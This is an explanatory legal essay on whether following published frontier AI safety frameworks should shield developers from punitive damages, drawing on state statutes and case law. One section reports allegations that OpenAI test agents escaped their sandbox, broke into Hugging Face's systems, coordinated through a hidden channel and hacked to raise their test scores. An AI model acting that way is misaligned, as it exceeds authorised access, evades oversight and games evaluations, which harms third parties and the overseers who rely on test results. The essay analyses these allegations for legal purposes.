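# Should following published safety frameworks shield frontier AI developers from punitive damages?

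## Punitive damages and frontier safety frameworks

Punitive damages, which some statutes call exemplary damages, are money that an American court orders a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation, to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. A frontier safety framework is a document stating which catastrophic risks a developer of the most capable AI models tests for, which test results oblige it to act, and what it then does. About a dozen companies have published one, and three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to do so. If a model from one of these companies contributes to a disaster and the victims sue, the company will probably answer that it followed its framework. Bills on AI liability have begun to take different positions on whether that defense should spare the company punitive damages while still leaving it to pay compensation.

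### What a defendant can owe

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. The injured person (the plaintiff), not a prosecutor, brings the case and has to prove that the defendant caused the harm and is legally responsible for it. How much the defendant owes depends heavily on the basis for that responsibility.

Suppose a tenant falls when a stair railing gives way, and the medical costs and lost wages come to $20,000. If the landlord never checked the railing, though a reasonable person would have, the landlord was negligent, which means failing to take reasonable care, and the tenant recovers $20,000. If a repairman had warned the landlord in writing that the railing would not hold an adult's weight, and the landlord painted over the rust and rented out the apartment anyway, the landlord was reckless, which means going ahead despite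 knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. A jury could then add, say, $60,000 as punishment. If nobody was careless, but the railing left the factory with a flaw in a weld that no inspection would have caught, the manufacturer still owes the $20,000, because sellers of defective products face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

Compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, are $20,000 in every version of the story. Only the landlord who knew pays punitive damages, at a punitive ratio (punitive divided by compensatory damages) of 3. Nearly every state bars punitive damages for ordinary negligence, and many require "clear and convincing" proof of the worse conduct, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" required for compensation. Some states also allow punitive damages for gross negligence, a failure of care far worse than ordinary negligence, and states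 differ on whether the defendant must have been aware of the risk.

Someone injured by an AI system could plead any of these grounds, although courts have not settled how far product liability applies to software. Winning on strict liability alone would bring only compensation. To get punitive damages, the plaintiff would have to prove what the developer knew and how it behaved, and both sides would look early to the developer's framework and test records for evidence.

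### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one that September, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, G42 and Naver. Six companies that had made the Seoul commitment still had none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

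Most frontier safety frameworks set conditional rules. The company chooses which risks to cover, most often cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with biological weapons. For each risk, it describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new precautions. It tests its models against the threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training. When a model comes close to the threshold, the company tightens protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and adds safeguards on use, such as limits on who gets access.

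OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets firm thresholds and consequences for biological risk, but the company itself judges whether the risk is small enough. A model reaches "High" capability if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" capability if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process for a threat without human help. At that level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

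The twelve frameworks differ considerably in how much they commit developers to. By METR's count, all of them describe safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight, and a procedure for amending the document. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing hard enough to draw out a model's full capabilities. A developer whose framework has no condition for halting development cannot breach such a condition. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, which outsiders can check much more easily than the qualitative thresholds Microsoft chose for flexibility.

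Outside assessors have criticized the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the same number of companies, found the commitments so vague that a reader often could not determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. These scores depend on the grader's criteria, and frameworks have expanded since. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety, found fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The criticism of vagueness matters more here than the scores, because a court can hardly reward a company for keeping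 a commitment if nobody can tell what it required.

### What three states require

No American law required a company to have a safety framework until California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with Senate Bill 315. All three laws place the duty on a "large frontier developer," meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

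Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The same wording appears in the California law (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the amended New York text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), and the Illinois text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes the company's promises legal duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, accordingly describes a developer's commitments in its California framework as legally binding.

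| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Duty to comply with own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
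| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Private suit for breach of the statute | No provision either way on frameworks | Statute creates none | Statute creates none |
| Other legal rights and remedies | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The New York dates come from Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The Illinois act as a whole takes effect a year before its framework duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the ownership disclosures and whistleblower protections to January 2027, and the framework and audit duties to January 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, only California's framework duty is in force among the three states.

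The statutes share a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was already public in much the same form does not count, nor does a fall in the value of a company's shares. A framework that satisfies the law may therefore not address an accident that kills thirty people, or a disaster of some other kind.

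Developers must now have a framework and follow it, but within that definition they still decide most of its substance. California lists ten topics, among them thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its models, and asks the developer to describe how it "approaches" each. New York asks for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them, which is somewhat more demanding. None of the three laws sets a threshold, prescribes a safeguard or requires an official to approve a framework before it takes effect. A developer may make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

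The penalties are small compared with the harms in the definition. A company that barely qualifies as a large developer has $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is 0.2% of its revenue for the year. The fine is also only 0.1% of the $1 billion in property damage that makes an incident catastrophic. A developer might commit several violations, and a public finding of breach would also harm it. Even so, effective financial pressure on a large developer will have to come mostly from lawsuits by victims.

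The California, New York and Illinois statutes all leave a victim free to bring an ordinary tort suit and ask for punitive damages on the ordinary grounds. All three provide that their duties add to those in other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's act adds that a developer remains free to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. Only the attorney general can collect the California penalty, and the California law does not address whether a private person may sue over a breached framework (it does let employees sue over retaliation). New York and Illinois rule out any reading of their acts that would create a private claim over a breached framework.

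None of the three laws contains a shield from punitive damages. Each lets a developer satisfy certain state duties by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated. The drafters therefore had a model for treating compliance with one set of rules as compliance with another, but they used it only for duties the developer owes the state.

### The shield and its neighbors

Suppose a model helps an attacker cause $2 billion in provable losses, and a jury finds the developer liable. The jury would add $4 billion in punitive damages if no rule about safety frameworks applied. The developer proves that it followed its framework throughout. Full immunity bars both compensation and punitive damages, so the victims would collect nothing from the developer. A punitive-damages shield bars only punitive damages, and only if the defendant met a stated standard, so the victims would collect $2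 billion. If the law merely lets the jury hear about the framework, they would collect $2 billion plus whatever punitive damages the jury still thinks right after learning about the tests and safeguards, which could be anywhere from nothing to the full $4 billion.

A legislature could choose a rule between the last two by creating a rebuttable presumption. The court would then have to conclude that a developer that followed its framework does not deserve punishment, unless the victims prove that it does.

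All these rules rest on what lawyers call the regulatory-compliance defense, the general argument that meeting a government safety standard should defeat or reduce liability. Frontier frameworks fit that argument awkwardly because the company writes the standard itself, even though the government requires it to have a framework.

The shield would also affect fairly few cases. Most states don't allow punitive damages for mere negligence, so the shield would change the outcome only where a jury would otherwise have found recklessness or worse by a developer that had followed its framework. People who think such a finding would nearly always be a mistake, caused by hindsight and anger at a large company, will see the shield as protection against error. Others think a company can follow its own framework in every detail while knowingly running a terrible risk, and they will see the shield as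 protecting those who most deserve punishment. Much of the disagreement is about how often each of these things would happen.

A legislature would have to decide exactly what the shield bars. Compensatory damages include money for pain and grief, which has no fixed amount, so a jury barred from awarding punitive damages could award more for these harms instead. The legislature would also have to decide whether the shield covers only catastrophic harm, as the statutes define it, or every injury that a frontier model causes.

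It is harder to decide what counts as following the framework, first because a developer may have more than one. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal practice. If a shield required compliance only with the legal document, a developer could break its stricter voluntary policy and keep the protection. If it required compliance with both, each extra promise would add a way to lose the protection, and lawyers would advise making fewer promises. A shield would also have to specify which version of a framework applies, since a model trained under one version may cause harm under another. METR's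 *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy between September 2023 and the middle of 2026.

A shield also requires someone to check whether the developer followed its framework. In California and New York, developers report on their own compliance and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it, though the ban exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A shield could include a similar fraud exception, removing protection from a defendant who hid or misstated material safety information, but victims would then have to uncover the misstatement themselves. Illinois will have outside auditors from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Each year, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied"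 with the framework section of the act and describe any material deviations. That report covers the developer's whole program, but a court applying a shield would need to know whether the developer kept the particular commitments relevant to the harm, for the model that caused it, at the time when keeping them would have mattered.

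## What counts as reckless, and what following a framework proves

Where no shield exists, a developer's compliance record matters to punitive damages mainly as evidence of what the people in charge knew when they went ahead. States differ in how much knowledge they require. Several of the largest developers are based in California, where Civil Code section 3294 requires a plaintiff to prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence.

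### What the defendant must have known

Malice means either an intention to injure or "despicable conduct" carried on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others." Hardly any plaintiff could prove that an AI company intended to injure, so the second is the realistic route. Oppression also requires conscious disregard, along with cruel and unjust hardship. Fraud means deliberately misstating or hiding an important fact to take someone's property or legal rights, or to injure them in some other way.

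Many other states require recklessness, but they don't all define it the same way. Bexis, a defense lawyer who blogs about drug and medical-device litigation, traced the difference in 2009 to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that courts often adopt. Under the Restatement, people are reckless if they know the facts that make a situation very dangerous and deliberately go ahead anyway, or if they know those facts but fail to see a danger that a reasonable person would have seen. Pennsylvania allows punitive damages only against defendants who were aware of the danger, and gross negligence is not enough. Arkansas allows them against a defendant who "knew or ought to have known" that harm would probably follow.

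Suppose a test shows a model helping an amateur get past the step where people trying to make a toxin usually fail, but the executives who read the result sincerely believe it is a fluke. A Pennsylvania jury could not award punitive damages against the company, though an Arkansas jury perhaps could.

Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. In California, a corporation owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if an officer, director or managing agent authorized the act, approved it afterward, committed the wrong personally, or knowingly employed someone unfit in conscious disregard of other people's safety. California courts reserve the term "managing agent" for people whose decisions shape company policy, so an engineer's worried message proves little unless the plaintiff shows it reached someone senior. The plaintiff must also prove this link by clear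 and convincing evidence, according to the notes to the state's model jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*. Plaintiffs therefore target senior executives. In a complaint against OpenAI over harm to Floridians, for example, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally of "reckless and willful conduct".

### How judges measure blame

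State law decides whether a jury may award punitive damages. The federal Constitution limits the amount, and judges reviewing an award look first at reprehensibility, meaning how blameworthy the conduct was. This test comes from two U.S. Supreme Court cases, BMW of North America v. Gore (1996) and State Farm v. Campbell (2003).

Ira Gore bought a new BMW in Alabama in 1990 for about $40,750 and learned nine months later that BMW had repainted it before the sale, at a cost of $601.37. Under a policy dating from 1983, BMW sold repaired cars as new, without telling the dealer, if the repair cost no more than 3% of the retail price. Gore's repair cost about 1.5%. The jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court reduced the punitive damages to $2 million, and in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996) the U.S. Supreme Court overturned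 the reduced award as grossly excessive.

The defendant behaved much worse in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a crash that killed one driver and permanently disabled another. State Farm, his insurer, could have settled for the policy limit of $50,000, but it went to trial against the advice of one of its own investigators and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. The verdict against Campbell was $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the excess, and its lawyer suggested that the couple put up for-sale signs. The company later paid in full, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith and fraud. The Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court agreed that State Farm deserved some punishment but found this award far too large, partly because the Utah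 courts had punished the company for two decades of nationwide practices that had not harmed the Campbells.

Under *State Farm*, judges consider whether the harm was physical rather than economic, whether the defendant showed indifference to or reckless disregard of health or safety, whether the target was financially vulnerable, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether the harm came from malice, trickery or deceit rather than accident. A single factor in the plaintiff's favor may not be enough to sustain a punitive award, and any such award is suspect if none is present.

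Courts treat physical harm as worse than economic harm, and an AI disaster could cause either. A model could help someone spread a pathogen or empty bank accounts.

The framework is most directly relevant to whether the developer disregarded health or safety. Together with the test records, it gives the court dated evidence of what the developer looked for, what it found and what it did next.

The victims' financial vulnerability will usually be a minor factor in AI disasters, because a developer does not choose whom a stranger attacks with its model, whereas an insurer chooses which customers to exploit.

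Repeated misconduct could count heavily against a developer, but only if the earlier conduct resembled the conduct that caused the harm. If a developer had twice released models without finishing its biological tests, that history would count against it after a biological attack, but a history of privacy violations should not.

A published framework exposes a developer most to a finding of deceit, because each commitment in it is a statement that may turn out to be false. A company that knowingly misreports its own testing looks much more like State Farm, whose employees altered records, than like BMW.

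### The argument for a shield

The main argument for a shield has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A court should punish a developer only if the developer consciously disregarded a serious risk.
2. A developer that follows its framework attends to the risk.
3. So a court should not punish a developer that followed its framework.

The first premise describes Pennsylvania law well, and California law too, apart from fraud and intentional injury. It doesn't describe the law in Arkansas, or in states that allow punitive damages for gross negligence even when the defendant was unaware of the risk. A supporter of the shield can reply that those states punish too readily, and there is some basis for that in older law. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), a job-discrimination case, the Supreme Court reviewed the traditional rules and found that courts had most often tied punitive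 damages to the defendant's motive or intent.

The second premise is ambiguous because people can disregard a risk either by never looking at it or by looking carefully and going ahead regardless. The landlord who painted over the rusty railing had paid close attention to it but still disregarded the danger. A developer that follows its framework has at least looked at the risks the framework covers. Whether it went ahead regardless depends on whether its tests could detect the danger, whether a bad result would have stopped the release, and what its leaders believed about both.

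A supporter of the shield can repair the argument by adding that the developer's leaders honestly believed the framework was adequate. If they did, it is hard to see how they consciously disregarded the risk. But the argument then depends on that belief, and the only way to find out whether they held it is to examine their messages, meetings and warnings. The shield is meant to spare compliant developers that inquiry.

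Compliance is still good, and sometimes very good, evidence of honest belief. A developer whose model did badly on a demanding test had a reason to think the model was safe, and the plaintiff would have to overcome that reason with clear and convincing evidence. Some courts are also reluctant to punish one side of a real technical dispute. Bexis cites Iowa decisions that reject punitive damages where people could reasonably disagree about a product's risks and benefits, and similar rulings from Illinois and Maryland. Experts disagree about how much today's models help attackers, and a developer would point to that disagreement in its defense. Weighing the cost of a precaution does not prove recklessness either. Pennsylvania's highest court said so in 2005 about a company that had considered money when deciding whether to add safety features to its lighters.

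A plaintiff can also use the framework against the developer, as evidence that it knew models in general might become dangerous. After a biological attack, for example, the plaintiff can cite the framework's description of how a model might help a novice build a weapon. Someone suing over a defective ladder may spend years looking for comparable evidence that the manufacturer knew ladders of that kind collapsed. The plaintiff in the AI case would still need test results or internal messages to show that the developer knew this particular model had become dangerous.

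Bexis cites a federal court in Pennsylvania that refused in 2009 to treat a product's warnings as evidence of guilty knowledge, because they showed that the company was trying to reduce accidents. The same reasoning protects a developer that names a danger in a safety document and then acts on it, but it gives much less protection to one that finds signs of the danger it named in a test and releases the model unchanged.

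The developer also wrote the standard it claims to have met. *Gore* is the closest Supreme Court precedent on this point, because BMW had followed a 3% disclosure threshold that it set itself. The Court found no evidence that BMW had chosen the threshold in bad faith, and noted that it matched the strictest state disclosure law then in force. A developer could fairly cite the case to show that following a self-written threshold in good faith makes a company less blameworthy.

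But BMW could show that its policy was consistent with the disclosure laws of roughly 25 states. The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI contain no thresholds, so a developer can only point to what other companies chose, and those companies have the same reasons to be lenient. The justices in *Gore* also accepted that Alabama's interest in honest dealing justified some sanction beyond compensation, but objected to the $2 million award. BMW's policy also covered only which paint repairs to disclose. The case supports counting good-faith compliance in the developer's favor, but not barring punitive damages.

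### A good-faith exception from employment law

*Kolstad* comes closer to a shield. Carole Kolstad's employer, the American Dental Association, gave a promotion she wanted to a male colleague in 1992. A jury found sex discrimination and awarded $52,718 in back pay, but the trial judge did not let it consider punitive damages. Federal law allows them in cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act if the employer acted with malice or "reckless indifference" to the employee's rights. The Supreme Court held that an employer meets this standard only if it discriminates while aware that it may be breaking federal law.

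The Court then considered whether a company that has tried to prevent discrimination can owe punitive damages when a manager knowingly discriminates. Under the usual rules it could, even for acts on the job that it had forbidden. By five votes to four, the justices made an exception for managers' discriminatory decisions that go against the employer's "good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII." The four dissenters thought the Court should not have taken up the question in that case. The Court did not decide whether the dental association had made such efforts. It sent the case back, noting that the lower courts might have to ask whether the association had tried to enforce an antidiscrimination policy, which is more than having one on paper.

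The majority gave two reasons. The first was that courts should not ordinarily punish someone who is personally innocent. The second was that the usual rules would discourage employers from training their staff, because the more an employer teaches its managers about discrimination law, the easier it becomes to prove that a manager who discriminated knew it was illegal.

The point about incentives applies well to AI. A developer that tests its models thoroughly learns more about how they could do harm, and everything it learns is potential evidence. If juries treat that evidence as proof of guilt, lawyers will advise developers to test less thoroughly. A large developer in California can't respond by dropping its framework, but it has a lot of freedom in how thoroughly it tests.

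The rest of *Kolstad* applies poorly to AI developers. It protects a company whose manager went against company policy. An AI equivalent would be a manager who skips a required test and hides this from the company's leaders. But a developer asking for a shield usually says that everyone followed the policy and senior people approved the release, so it can't present itself as the innocent employer of a guilty manager.

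The employers in *Kolstad* were also trying to obey a law that Congress had written, whereas a developer chooses most of what its framework requires. State courts don't have to follow *Kolstad* in tort cases, because the justices were interpreting a federal statute meant to prevent discrimination. They also acknowledged that states disagree about when to punish companies for what their employees do. Bexis, a defense lawyer, argues that product-liability courts should reason the same way, but the argument rests on analogy.

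### One catastrophe in four versions

Suppose several people with little scientific training use a developer's newest model to make a toxin and release it in a convention center, killing 120 people. A jury finds the developer liable for $1.5 billion in compensation. The developer's safety framework required testing each model's biological and chemical skills before release, and adding safeguards to any model that scored above 60. In every version below, the developer owes the $1.5 billion, and a punitive award of the same size would double the total.

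The example assumes a state where families can seek punitive damages over a death. In California, relatives can recover punitive damages over a death only if it resulted from a homicide for which the defendant has been convicted of a felony. But the estate of a victim who lived for a while after the attack could seek them for the harm done before death.

In the first version, the model scores 41. The developer's scientists consider the test sound, nobody has told the leaders otherwise, and the company releases the model without the extra safeguards. After the attack, investigators find that the test had no questions about fixing failed laboratory steps, where the model helped the attackers most. The jury finds the developer negligent because a reasonable developer would have noticed the gap. Nobody consciously disregarded a danger, so a judge in Pennsylvania ought to reject punitive damages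 with or without a shield. A shield would still protect the developer from an angry jury, and it would change the rule in a state like Arkansas, where a plaintiff can argue that the developer should have known.

In the second version, the model again scores 41, but before the release two staff biologists warn in a memo that the test covers textbook knowledge and would miss this kind of practical help. The head of safety, an officer of the company, takes the memo to the chief executive. The company releases the model on schedule. The framework does not require anyone to answer objections to the test, so the developer has followed it in full. A jury could still find conscious disregard, because two senior people knew that a low score was weak evidence that the model was safe.

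The developer could reasonably answer that large companies produce many warnings, most of them wrong, and that after a disaster it is easy to find the one that came true. Perhaps other biologists had read the memo and explained why they disagreed. The result should depend on how specific the warning was, who read it, and whether anyone responded to its substance. If the warning never got past a team leader, California's rule about managing agents would probably defeat the claim. If following the framework were enough to shield the developer, all of these questions would be irrelevant to punishment.

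In the third version, the model scores 68. A month before release, the leaders raise the threshold from 60 to 75 and publish the new framework with a justification, as California law permits. They then release the model without the extra safeguards and can truthfully say that they followed the framework in force. Their reasons for the change now matter a great deal. If they raised the threshold because new research had shown that models scoring in the high 60s gave novices no real help, they were responding to evidence. If they raised it to avoid the safeguards because a competitor was about to launch, the old threshold becomes the plaintiff's best evidence, since the company itself had said that the danger began at 60. The timing also calls for an explanation, because the leaders changed the threshold after the score came in, whereas BMW had adopted its 3% rule seven years before Gore bought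 the car. But timing alone would not prove bad faith by clear and convincing evidence.

In the fourth version, a senior executive with authority over releases has staff skip the test to save two weeks, and the company reports that it complied with its framework. No shield that depends on compliance would apply. The jury could find malice, and a judge reviewing the award would see physical harm, disregard of safety and deceit. The plaintiffs might do better to rely on malice than on fraud, because fraud in California requires an intent to injure someone or deprive them of property or rights, and the executive may have intended only to meet a deadline.

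Even a secret breach of a framework does not always justify punitive damages. Under *State Farm*, a court may punish only the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, so a skipped cybersecurity test should not add punitive damages after a poisoning. The company could also avoid them if a mid-level employee had skipped the test and hidden that from their superiors. *Kolstad* and California's managing-agent rule both address that situation.

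A shield would therefore matter most where staff had warned about the test or leaders had changed the threshold. In both situations the developer has certainly complied with its framework, but its leaders' good faith is in doubt.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability with GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The agents gained administrator control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging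 Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack to get data that would raise their test scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers meant to stop dangerous hacking. OpenAI took steps after the incident but calls the suit "completely without merit."

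LASST's suit asks for an injunction, not damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorization or to engage in unfair business practices, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Section 3294 allows punitive damages only in addition to actual damages, so the case as filed can't produce a punitive award.

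Some of the allegations would still matter in a case that could lead to punitive damages. LASST claims that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." It also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the statute, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm." This removes one excuse, but it does not help a plaintiff prove malice. Even if seven hundred agents broke in on purpose, a court applying section 3294 would still ask what an officer, director or managing agent of OpenAI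 knew.

Hugging Face could bring the stronger claim. California's computer-crime statute, Penal Code section 502, lets the owner of a hacked system sue for its losses, and for punitive damages if the owner proves malice, oppression or fraud. Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit. Its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

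If Hugging Face sued, most of the reprehensibility factors would favor OpenAI. The known harm was economic, a company able to ask for $100 million in computing is not an obviously vulnerable target, and OpenAI disclosed its role within days of Hugging Face's own announcement. Repetition might favor Hugging Face, since Constantin reports that LASST's complaint lists other break-ins, including one at the software repository RubyGems in May. But these came to light only after July, and the RubyGems attack would help prove conscious disregard in July only if someone senior at OpenAI already knew about it.

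The evidence about what OpenAI's leaders knew is mixed. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents were responsible for the attack, so it's unlikely that anyone in charge knowingly let it continue. But the leaders may still have knowingly taken a serious risk when they gave so many agents hacking tasks with the classifiers off. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behavior. A general prediction is weaker evidence than a warning about the particular test, but it would make it hard for the company to say that nobody could have imagined the danger.

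The breach also casts some doubt on the premise that developers who follow a framework are attending to the risk, because it happened during a safety test. Many frameworks commit developers to testing hard enough to draw out a model's full abilities, and testing hacking ability with the safeguards on may understate it. A developer could therefore create a danger by doing what its framework requires. Under a shield, a court would have to decide whether the framework also covered keeping the agents contained during the test. If it did not, OpenAI could have complied fully with the framework and still let the agents out.

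Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite, making developers strictly liable however careful they had been. Porcaro concedes that courts have usually limited this category to activities that threaten physical harm, which the Hugging Face breach did not cause. If courts extended it to AI, a safety framework would no longer affect whether the developer owed compensation, but it would still be evidence on whether the developer deserved punishment.

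## How courts treat compliance with safety standards

Courts have decided many cases in which a defendant caused harm while obeying the safety rules that applied to it. Nearly all of them concern things the government regulates, such as clothing, drugs, cars and nuclear fuel. These cases are the best guide to how a court would treat a developer's compliance record if no statute specified how much weight to give it.

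### Why breach counts for more than compliance

A company that breaks a safety regulation and injures someone as a result is usually negligent for that reason alone, but obeying the regulation is only some evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may still find the company negligent. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma found that courts had applied this rule about compliance to aircraft and prescription drugs. An aircraft maker can be liable for a bad design that the federal government certified, and a drug company can be negligent for skipping a test that no regulation required.

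The usual explanation is that regulations are minimum standards. A regulator writes rules for a whole industry and can't anticipate every hazard, so a company may know about a danger the rules don't address. Someone who drives 60 miles per hour through thick fog may be careless even if the speed limit is 65.

The Oklahoma judge added a reason that applies to new technologies, including frontier AI, which is at a similar stage to early nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear plants, had to write its first safety rules before the problems had appeared. It expected companies to add their own precautions and kept changing the rules as it learned more. The judge thought it unwise to treat such rules as a complete account of reasonable care.

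*The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense* (Ausness, 1996) found that very few jurisdictions accept compliance as a complete defense to liability. *Punitive Damages and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Schwartz and Silverman, 2005) cites a Maryland ruling that meeting a statutory standard can amount to due care if nothing unusual called for extra caution. Georgia's highest court refused to treat compliance with federal car-safety standards as conclusive, warning in an opinion published by FindLaw against granting "complete immunity from design defect liability to an entire industry."

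These rulings concern compensation. When a plaintiff also asks for punitive damages, a company that tried to obey the rules can at least claim that it cared about safety. Courts disagree about how much that claim should protect the company from punitive damages.

### Flammable pajamas and escaped plutonium

In December 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc reached across an electric stove, and her cotton flannelette pajamas touched a burner and caught fire. The burns left permanent scars on 20% of her body. A jury ordered Riegel Textile, which made the fabric, to pay $750,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp.* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both awards.

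Riegel's fabric had passed the federal flammability test, in which a tester held a small flame to a dried strip of cloth for one second. Brushed cloth like flannelette passed if it did not catch fire, or if the flame took more than four seconds to travel five inches. On Riegel's fabric it took 9.8 seconds. But newspaper also passed, with a 48% margin of safety. When an expert dressed a mannequin in a copy of the pajamas and lit the hem, the front burned up to the neck in four or five seconds, only slightly longer than pajamas made of newsprint took.

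Riegel argued that a company relying on an official test could not have the guilty state of mind that punitive damages require. The court rejected this because Riegel had known that the test was worthless for its product. Its head of research had told a top official that newspaper passed the test. In a 1956 memo headed "Flammability Liability," another top official wrote that the company was "sitting on somewhat of a powder keg." According to a 1968 letter, trials with flame-retardant flannelette had gone well, but because of the cost, Riegel would not sell it until federal law required it. The letter is weaker evidence than the memo because Riegel had already shipped the fabric for Lee Ann's pajamas by August 1967.

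The court also noted that the textile industry had devised the test before Congress adopted it. It held that compliance may be relevant to punitive damages but does not rule them out. *Gryc* was a strong case for punishment on other grounds too. *Punitive Damages Awards in Strict Products Liability Litigation*, a 1981 law review comment, found four facts recurring in such cases, all of them present in *Gryc*: the company knew of the danger, it knew of earlier injuries, it delayed, and it could have afforded a safer design. The plaintiffs also faced a lower burden of proof than clear and convincing evidence, an advantage most plaintiffs would lack today, and Riegel objected to it too late.

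Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. Plutonium from the plant contaminated her apartment, about twenty miles away, and nobody proved how it got there. After her death, a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee asked the judge to rule that substantial compliance with federal regulations barred punitive damages. The judge refused, reasoning that a federal certificate would not excuse an aircraft maker that knew its plane might crash. The litigation went on for years, and Kerr-McGee did not end up paying the $10 million the jury had awarded.

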